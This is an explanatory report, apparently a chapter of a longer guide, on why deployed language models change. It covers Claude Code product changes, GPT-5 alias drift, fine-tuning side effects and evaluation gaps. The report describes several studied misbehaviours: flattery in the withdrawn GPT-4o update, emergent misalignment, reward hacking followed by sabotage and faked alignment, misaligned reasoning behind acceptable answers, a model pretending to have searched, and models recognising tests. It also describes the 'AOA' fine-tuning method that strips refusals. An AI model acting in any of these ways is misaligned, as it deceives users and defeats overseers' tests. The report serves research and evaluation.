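In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product rather than in the model's weights. Some of these changes also affected Cowork and the company's toolkit for building agents.

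| Change | In effect | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning before each answer |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Repetition and odd choices in sessions resumed after a break |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The first change was a deliberate one, lowering Opus 4.6's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. A message in the program explained the new default, and users could switch back, but most didn't. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off.

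The second was a programming error. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic wanted to save time and money by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept clearing it on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. The model kept working with an increasingly incomplete record of its decisions.

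The bug got past human and automated code review as well as several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.

The third change added an instruction to the prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the limits.

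Anthropic states that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, was unaffected. A developer who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have found nothing wrong, while a colleague using the same model in Claude Code had good reason to complain. Claude Code users could also disagree with one another, depending on when and how they used it. On 12 April, all users should have had normal service, but a week earlier, someone returning from lunch would have had both of the first two problems.

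The explanation is plausible because each change has a date and a mechanism, but it again comes from the company itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes some outside evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had moved from reading code first towards editing it first, with less reasoning. This supports the users' claim that behaviour had changed, although session files alone cannot establish which layer was responsible. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is a single report, but it would be easy to check if providers published each change to their system prompts.

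### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. A second model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders scored the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

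The team compared its API tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed much more helpful than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which is a useful control because a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models.

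Kirgis and colleagues describe the October gap as of the same order of magnitude as the August gap, but in the opposite direction. That comparison relies on GPT-5's grades. Human graders gave the October conversations average scores of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The reversal is convincing, but its size depends on the grader, and 14 conversations are too few to estimate it precisely.

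The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI said would follow the version in ChatGPT, so changes under that name were to be expected. That spring, the company had already updated GPT-4o and then withdrawn the update after users complained about its flattery. If a researcher reports the model only as "GPT-5", readers can't tell which version produced the results.

Even on the same date, the alias behaved differently from ChatGPT. GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied the messages in by hand. For ChatGPT-5, the harmful-behaviour scores were close (1.95 and 2.26), but the API version was more helpful. Kirgis and colleagues suggest possible causes, including differences in fine-tuning, system prompts, filters and precision. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive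 conversations to a different model, and nothing indicated that the API did the same.

Nobody can now repeat these tests through the API. OpenAI shut down the GPT-4o alias in February 2026 and the GPT-5 one in July.

### Did a dated GPT-4o snapshot change?

A change in a dated snapshot would be more serious, because customers choose dated snapshots to avoid changes. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have found such a change in "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

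In Liu's experiment, an agent chooses among 11 ways of prompting a model, such as "solve step by step". GPT-4o compares each answer with one produced by a fixed method. If the agent's answer wins, the chosen strategy gains weight and the agent will use it more often. If it loses, the strategy loses weight. The agent learns one set of weights on text tasks and another on visual tasks. It then starts from the text weights and trains on the visual tasks. The *coupling coefficient* measures how much that head start changes the result:

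γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖

A value of zero means that the two sets of weights are identical. In May 2026, eight runs gave values between 0.74 and 1.74, with a mean of 1.176. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave zero. According to Liu, the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the model.

The two batches clearly differ, but the statistics cannot show why. Exact zeros are a strange result for an updated model, because the agent picks its strategies at random, so two training runs should end with slightly different weights however the judge answers. In Liu's baseline test, even a judge that answered at random left the weights uneven. But if GPT-4o's replies never arrived, or the program could not read them, the weights might never have moved, and every comparison would then give exactly zero.

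Other results in the paper also suggest that the June zeros may not have come from an update at OpenAI. Zeros made up 97% of 30 runs in which DeepSeek's model judged its own answers, and 83% of 30 runs with a Qwen model as judge. An OpenAI update could not have caused those, although Liu suggests that DeepSeek's model may have been a poor judge. In a separate test with GPT-4o, accuracy and the measure of how uneven the weights were both came out as zero, and Liu excluded that result as a data artefact. The June zeros may well have been the same kind of artefact.

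The strongest evidence against a lasting update is Liu's own repeat. The May and June batches had reached GPT-4o through a proxy service called api2d. On 27 June, Liu used the same snapshot name through a different service, DMXAPI, and the coupling was strong again, averaging 1.254 over five runs, none of them zero. The original explanation would hold only if OpenAI had changed the snapshot and changed it back within weeks, or if the two services had supplied different versions under one name. The paper describes a run through DMXAPI as a completed replication on the official API, yet its list of limitations states that nobody attempted one.

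A fault in the test or at the proxy, api2d, therefore seems more likely than a silent update by OpenAI. Api2d could also have substituted another model, but that would still be a fault at the proxy. GPT-4o's raw replies from June would probably settle the question, because an error message or an empty reply is easy to tell apart from a changed preference.

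## What else does fine-tuning change besides the intended task?

Both providers and the businesses that use a model can change it. The appliance shop did so when it fine-tuned its assistant on old customer conversations. The shop wanted the assistant to learn about returns and deliveries, but the training may also have changed how it answers requests that never came up in those conversations, such as a request for help with insurance fraud.

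### Why narrow training reaches distant behaviour

The same parameters in a language model contribute to different tasks, such as answering a question about a refund, writing a poem and refusing a request. Fine-tuning adjusts these parameters to make the answers in the new examples more likely, and the training loss is computed only on those examples.

Write L_new for the model's loss on the shop's conversations and L_old for its loss on refusals that it learned earlier. One small training step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L_new, so the loss on the refusals changes by roughly

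ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

If the product in brackets is positive, both sets of examples move the parameters the same way, and fine-tuning also improves the refusals. If it is zero, the refusals don't change. If it is negative, each step makes the refusals less likely, and nothing corrects this because the training does not minimise L_old.

The shop's conversations could easily make the product negative. Its staff nearly always begin by agreeing to help, so training on their replies makes the model more likely to open with "Of course", perhaps regardless of the request. This matters because safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, according to research cited in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026).

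### Harmless data and lost refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst rating.

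| Training set | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about fraud and malware more than most other refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so two teams could train on the same conversations and weaken refusals by different amounts.

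Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the model adopts the name "AOA", for "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and carries out innocent requests. The examples contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on them for ten epochs, its replies to 87.3% of the harmful requests got the worst rating. The test prompts also used the new name, but before fine-tuning, none of the replies to those prompts got that rating.

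Adding refusals to the training data at least partly restores L_old to the objective. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate. They suggested that the damage might occur because the model forgets its safety training or because training it to be helpful works against training it to be harmless.

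Newer models show the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on OpenOrca, another harmless set of general instructions, and reported refusal rates of 60.5% to 65.5% in one comparison. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that models that take spoken input refused less often after fine-tuning but could still detect harmful content. If text models behave the same way, asking the shop's assistant whether a request is harmful would be a poor test of whether it will refuse.

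### Models adapted for medicine, law and finance

Specialised models show smaller and less consistent effects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication.

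The medical models violated medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often than their counterparts on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). Seven of the 14 did better. The UltraMedical models and the large version of MedGemma improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and the small version of MedGemma got worse.

This is the closest evidence here to commercial practice, because developers released these models for medical work rather than to study side effects. But most of them derive from Llama, and the Llama models in the study violated medical ethics in 81% of cases on average, so medical training had little safety left to remove.

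Paramkusham ran a more controlled comparison, fine-tuning three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the two models that had undergone safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by only 3.3 points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 on healthcare. Gemma-2 also lost 5.6 to 6.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, after training on healthcare or finance. Llama 3.2 gained about 2 points on the same test after training on law or finance.

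Mixing safety text into the fine-tuning data helped in Qi and colleagues' tests, but in Paramkusham's it raised compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average. Paramkusham's safety text came from a general collection of preferred chat replies that covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so it may have taught the models to comply as much as to refuse.

A scoring error in an early version of Paramkusham's results made Llama's safety appear to collapse. The scoring program searched replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" typed with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals with a curly one. This inflated Llama's apparent compliance several-fold until Paramkusham corrected the program.

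Fine-tuning can affect bias and truthfulness as well as refusals. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on programming exercises improved a model's Python but increased its stereotype bias, and training on medical exam questions raised exam scores but usually lowered truthfulness. In one of the paper's four settings, fine-tuning improved the behaviour that the researchers were trying to protect. The paper also estimates that most of the medical examples that helped with the exam also affected the protected behaviour, so limiting the damage with its method meant losing some exam accuracy.

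Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. In *SafeTune*, a paper on their company's repair tools, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of published fine-tuned models in which results varied from one safety benchmark to another within a single model family. A law firm that runs only one refusal test on its fine-tuned model could therefore miss a change that another test would detect.

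### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions, not just to harmful requests. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling users about the flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that some answers asserted that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting against the aims that developers trained the model to follow.

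*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the experiment's two controls. Training on secure code did not cause the misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for an educational purpose, such as testing a security scanner. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment, and the user's request must also have mattered.

The effect is often rare. Kaplan reports that Dickson repeated the training on nine open models in 2025 and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the training. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. Companies often request such formats so that other software can read the reply, and a test in ordinary prose could therefore understate the problem in their products.

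A model's resistance to misalignment also depends on the topic of the fine-tuning data. Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected by insecure code, according to Dickson's summary of the original study, although Giordani lists the coding version of Qwen 2.5 as one of the two most affected models. Nghiem and colleagues later caused misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. A model that resists insecure code may therefore still be vulnerable to other data.

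### Erosion or a general trait?

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text in almost any voice, including a murderous one, and later training suppresses most of those voices. Giordani argues that training on insecure code erodes this suppression rather than creating new behavior.

To test this, Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the pretrained one, the one trained to follow instructions, and the one further trained on insecure code. The instruction-trained version assigned a low probability to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the other two assigned it similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani also averaged each version's internal activity on the insecure code and took the difference between the instruction-trained and pretrained averages as an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the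 insecure-code version resembled the instruction-trained one in the early layers but moved back towards the pretrained one in the deeper layers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The direction was measured on insecure code, which the third version had learned to write, so some movement back along it was likely even if nothing else had changed. A pretrained model and a model playing a villain would also both assign high probability to a villain's answer, so that similarity does not show which of the two the fine-tuned model has become.

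Giordani's explanation of the educational control has a similar weakness. The malicious and educational examples seemed to push the weights in opposite directions, but only after Giordani subtracted the average push. If that average covered both sets, any two different sets would appear to push in opposite directions.

The rival account is that fine-tuning strengthens a general trait, which bad code and bad advice both express. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for such a trait with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features. The feature that pushed the original model most strongly towards misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a different character. The researchers named this feature the "toxic persona".

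*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening single features made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back nearly to normal. Because these experiments changed the features directly, they are stronger evidence of a cause than Giordani's comparisons. The trait account also easily explains the educational control, since someone who secretly plants a flaw has a different character from someone who supplies one on request.

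Fine-tuning can probably both strengthen harmful traits and erode safety training. Vetter and colleagues found that the same training strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Kaplan's results also fit a mixture of the two, although Kaplan favours the erosion explanation. Training on correct medical advice lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate by 19 points but did not detectably make the model more self-interested, whereas training on harmful advice did. Ordinary training may therefore be enough to weaken refusals, while a broader change of character may require harmful examples. Kaplan did not plan the comparison of refusals in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

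### Cheating on coding tasks

In Betley's experiment, people deliberately supplied bad examples, but in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), described by Kaplan, a model found the bad behaviour itself. While learning to code by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts, it learned to collect rewards by cheating instead of solving the tasks. It then behaved badly on six other evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned.

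MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the model further safety training with chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned on chat tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The safety training had worked only on inputs like those it used, so retraining the shop's assistant in chat might not stop it from paying out on a forwarded refund request.

Between 40% and 80% of the model's misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable final answer, so even a careful grader who saw only the answers would have passed them.

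### How small a change can a test detect?

Most studies of these side effects report rates before and after training. These rates can differ by chance because answers vary between runs, as GPT-3.5's did. Kaplan built a test that first measures this variation and then drift of known strength.

Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. One set had only correct answers, and the others replaced some (for example 25%, 50% or 75%) or all of them with subtly harmful ones. Since the amount of fine-tuning was also the same, comparing each model with the one trained only on correct answers isolates the effect of the harmful answers.

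The test has a separate set of questions for each of three dimensions:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require (30 questions, each worded six ways).
- **Oversight:** whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each worded six ways).
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses them (35 questions).

A larger language model classified each answer as aligned or not. *Drift* is the difference between two models in the percentage of aligned answers.

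Scoring each dimension separately showed declines that the overall score obscured. In a preliminary run with seven dimensions, training on only harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, though the drop in oversight was borderline. Selecting these two dimensions for their large drops would have exaggerated the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, the drop in self-interest shrank to 12 points.

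In the *null test*, each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero and any measured difference was noise. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and the classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

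From the noise, Kaplan calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. For self-interest, the smallest change detectable at that standard was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a ten-point drop in refusals could be reported as "no change".

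These limits are somewhat optimistic for Qwen with reasoning on, because the null test doesn't include variation between servers. Kaplan ran many of the fine-tuned Qwen versions on different servers from the version they were compared with, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to 3 points from one server to another.

### Reasoning can hide the change

The table shows drift in self-interest for the main training sets, and then the share of harmful answers to medical questions that were not in the training data.

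| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift: Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift: Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

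With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the training until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights drifted further with every increase in the harmful share. The 4.7-point drop at 25% is within the noise by itself, but it fits the pattern. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful data, the activity had shifted 71% as far as it did at 100%, so the training had changed the model even when the reasoned answers looked normal.

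Such internal readings also need a comparison. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful answers then added about half as much to that shift. But training on correct advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested, so an engineer who saw only the internal reading would have raised a false alarm.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though Kaplan's program usually interrupted the model before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, but that comparison is less certain.

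Kaplan considers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may allow the earlier safety training to influence the answer again. Or reasoning may raise every version's score so close to 100% that differences no longer show.

A ceiling effect can explain only a little of the difference between the results with reasoning off and on. With reasoning off, harmful training at 75% cut the rate of aligned answers from 87.8% to 57.4%, dividing the odds of an aligned answer by about 5.3. With reasoning on, the rate started at 96.6%. The same reduction in odds would have lowered it by about 12 points, to about 84%, but it fell by only 1.2 points.

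Qwen also did not seem to reach misaligned conclusions and then hide them, whereas MacDiarmid's model did. When 75% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. This count is rough because Kaplan's classifier had been checked on answers rather than on reasoning, but it is far below the 40–80% for MacDiarmid's model.

An operator may switch reasoning off to save money without changing the weights. If the shop had tested Qwen with reasoning on and then switched reasoning off for faster replies, its customers would have been using a configuration the shop had never tested.

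### Does this happen in ordinary fine-tuning?

Few businesses would knowingly train on data that is 75% harmful. Kaplan found no detectable drift in self-interest at the lowest harmful shares, from 1% to 7.5%, with reasoning on, but gives no results below 25% with reasoning off. The shop's old conversations might contain a few per cent of bad replies, such as refunds that staff approved against policy, and these results don't show how those replies would affect an assistant that doesn't reason.

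Another limitation is that both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kaplan tested them only in chat, on questions that two AI judges rated very test-like. Chua and colleagues had earlier trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers with reasoning on. This agrees with Kaplan's result at 100% harmful data, but Chua and colleagues did not test lower proportions, so nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift over as wide a range of proportions in larger models.

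Training on bad data seems to affect a model differently from putting bad text in its prompt. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question to the unmodified Qwen, with reasoning on. Its answers became no more self-interested, whereas training on entirely harmful answers had produced a drift of 12 points in the same mode. However, the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions when the exchanges were harmful, compared with none when they were correct.

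For ordinary fine-tuning, the loss of refusals is the better-supported risk, because it has appeared after training on harmless data in several kinds of model. This effect varies, as the medical and legal models show, so the shop would have to measure it in its own assistant. It could fine-tune one copy on all its old conversations and another on an equal number from which staff had removed the improper refunds. Comparing the two copies would show the effect of the bad examples, and comparing the second copy with the original model would show the effect of fine-tuning itself.

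## Why can an update pass its evaluations and still behave worse in use?

The appliance shop could compare two fine-tuned copies, but it would find only the differences that its tests measure. Large developers have the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in testing, then withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's review missed this behavior.

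### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made ChatGPT more *sycophantic*, meaning that it gave pleasing answers even when they didn't serve the user. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its engineers typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

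One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several such signals, so the total reward for an answer y is a weighted sum:

r(y) = Σ wₖ · rₖ(y)

A new signal therefore reduces the relative influence of the others. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user could each look harmless when tested alone but together favour the flattering answer. OpenAI similarly says that its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

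Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update's ability and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

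Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem. Even a few days of bad behaviour could therefore affect a lot of people.

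Usage had also changed by the time of the update. OpenAI said people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. Sycophancy that would only be a nuisance in spreadsheet help can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which called its view of the causes an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the user ratings contributed remains uncertain. The review's failure is much clearer, because the company lists what it tested and what it didn't.

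### Missing properties and missing inputs

An evaluation can miss a change because it doesn't measure the property that changed. This was the main problem with OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o, and adding more questions about mathematics or malicious requests would not have helped.

Some properties go untested because nobody has thought of them yet. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a web search. A developer could hardly have written a test for this in advance.

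Even a test of the right property can use the wrong inputs. If the test questions come from an older mix of requests, a simple bound limits how far the failure rate in use can differ from the one in the test. Let P be the test mix, Q the live mix and ℓ(x) the average loss on input x, between 0 for no failure and 1 for certain failure. Then

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · ℓ(x)

The sum is largest when every input that has become more common always fails and every other input never does. It then equals the total increase in the frequency of those inputs, which is called the *total variation distance*:

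TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The same argument works with P and Q swapped, so the two failure rates differ by at most TV(P, Q).

Suppose 5% of live traffic is of a kind missing from the test set, and the other 95% matches the test set exactly. The distance is 0.05, so the failure rate in use can be up to five points higher than in the test. A model that failed none of its tests could fail on 5% of live requests, and one that failed 2% could fail on 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%.

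At the appliance shop, hard requests rose from 10% to 30% of traffic, a distance of 0.2. The bound therefore limited the drop in the updated model's success rate to 20 points, and the actual drop was 9.4. A bound this loose can rule out a very large drop, but it is little use for choosing between two versions, especially when an update can do better than the previous version on the old mix of requests and worse on the new one.

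The bound also doesn't show which users the failures affect. If the untested 5% all come from Burmese speakers, a five-point rise in the average may mean that the assistant never works for them. And the bound holds only if the right answers stay the same, but they changed when the shop shortened its return period.

Nearly every long message is new, so the distance between two collections of whole messages is close to 1, which makes the bound useless. Sorting messages into a few kinds gives a smaller distance, but this works only if the model fails equally often on old and new messages of the same kind. It may not if, for example, trade customers' "routine" questions are harder than those of households.

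### Averages that hide changes

A score can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel. Suppose an update fixes c of n test questions and breaks b others. The score changes by (c − b)/n, but the share of questions with a different result is (c + b)/n. If the update fixes 40 questions in a thousand and breaks 40 others, the score is unchanged, but 8% of the results are different. The developer can count the two groups separately without running the questions again.

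An average can also hide a large drop for one group, as it did at the shop. In the A/B test of GPT-4o, even a separate average for angry users might have looked good, because someone whose anger the model encourages may rate the reply highly. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

### How many answers does a test need?

Rare failures need large samples. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

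p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and a 0.3% failure rate at that volume would mean almost 8 million failures a day.

Comparing two versions takes still more data. To detect a change from failure rate p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

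n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers, where 2.8 is the same figure as in Kaplan's calculation, for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. If the failure rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, this comes to about 4,050 answers per version. A developer who ran 1,000 would expect four failures from the old version and nine from the new one, which could easily be chance, even though the new version fails more than twice as often.

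Repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent. Running 405 prompts ten times each gives 4,050 answers, but if the model fails nearly every time on some prompts and almost never on others, the repeats add little information and the effective sample size is closer to 405.

Testing more properties raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if nothing has changed. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but require larger samples to detect the same change, so a developer who tests more properties should also sample more model answers for each one.

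### Testing a different system from the one in use

A deployed model may behave differently from the tested one even when both have the same weights. Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025 were in the software surrounding the model, and in Kaplan's experiments, switching off reasoning revealed drift that the reasoning had hidden.

Williams and colleagues measured how much this problem matters in practice. Before a new model's release, they took recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies with each misbehaviour as a forecast of its rate after release.

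The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

Such an error could have occurred because users' conversations had changed or because the test setup differed from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the setup. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real service, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since replaced it.

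For these models, an inaccurate copy of the service did more damage than slightly old conversations. The result covers a few successive versions of ChatGPT, whose users probably didn't change much between releases, so it might not hold for the appliance shop, where trade customers arrived all at once.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

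These figures measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. Many of the tests were also easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". There is little reason to expect a model to answer differently because it recognises a mathematics exam.

The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought somebody was testing its alignment. Such signs appeared in 26.8% of tests for scheming and 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. These figures miss any recognition that the model didn't write down. The researchers also found that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

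Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m in use, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of its tests. The measured rate is then

m_test = (1 − a) · m

With m = 1% and a = 27%, the test shows 0.73%, a tolerable error. With a = 99%, it shows 0.01%, which makes the test almost worthless.

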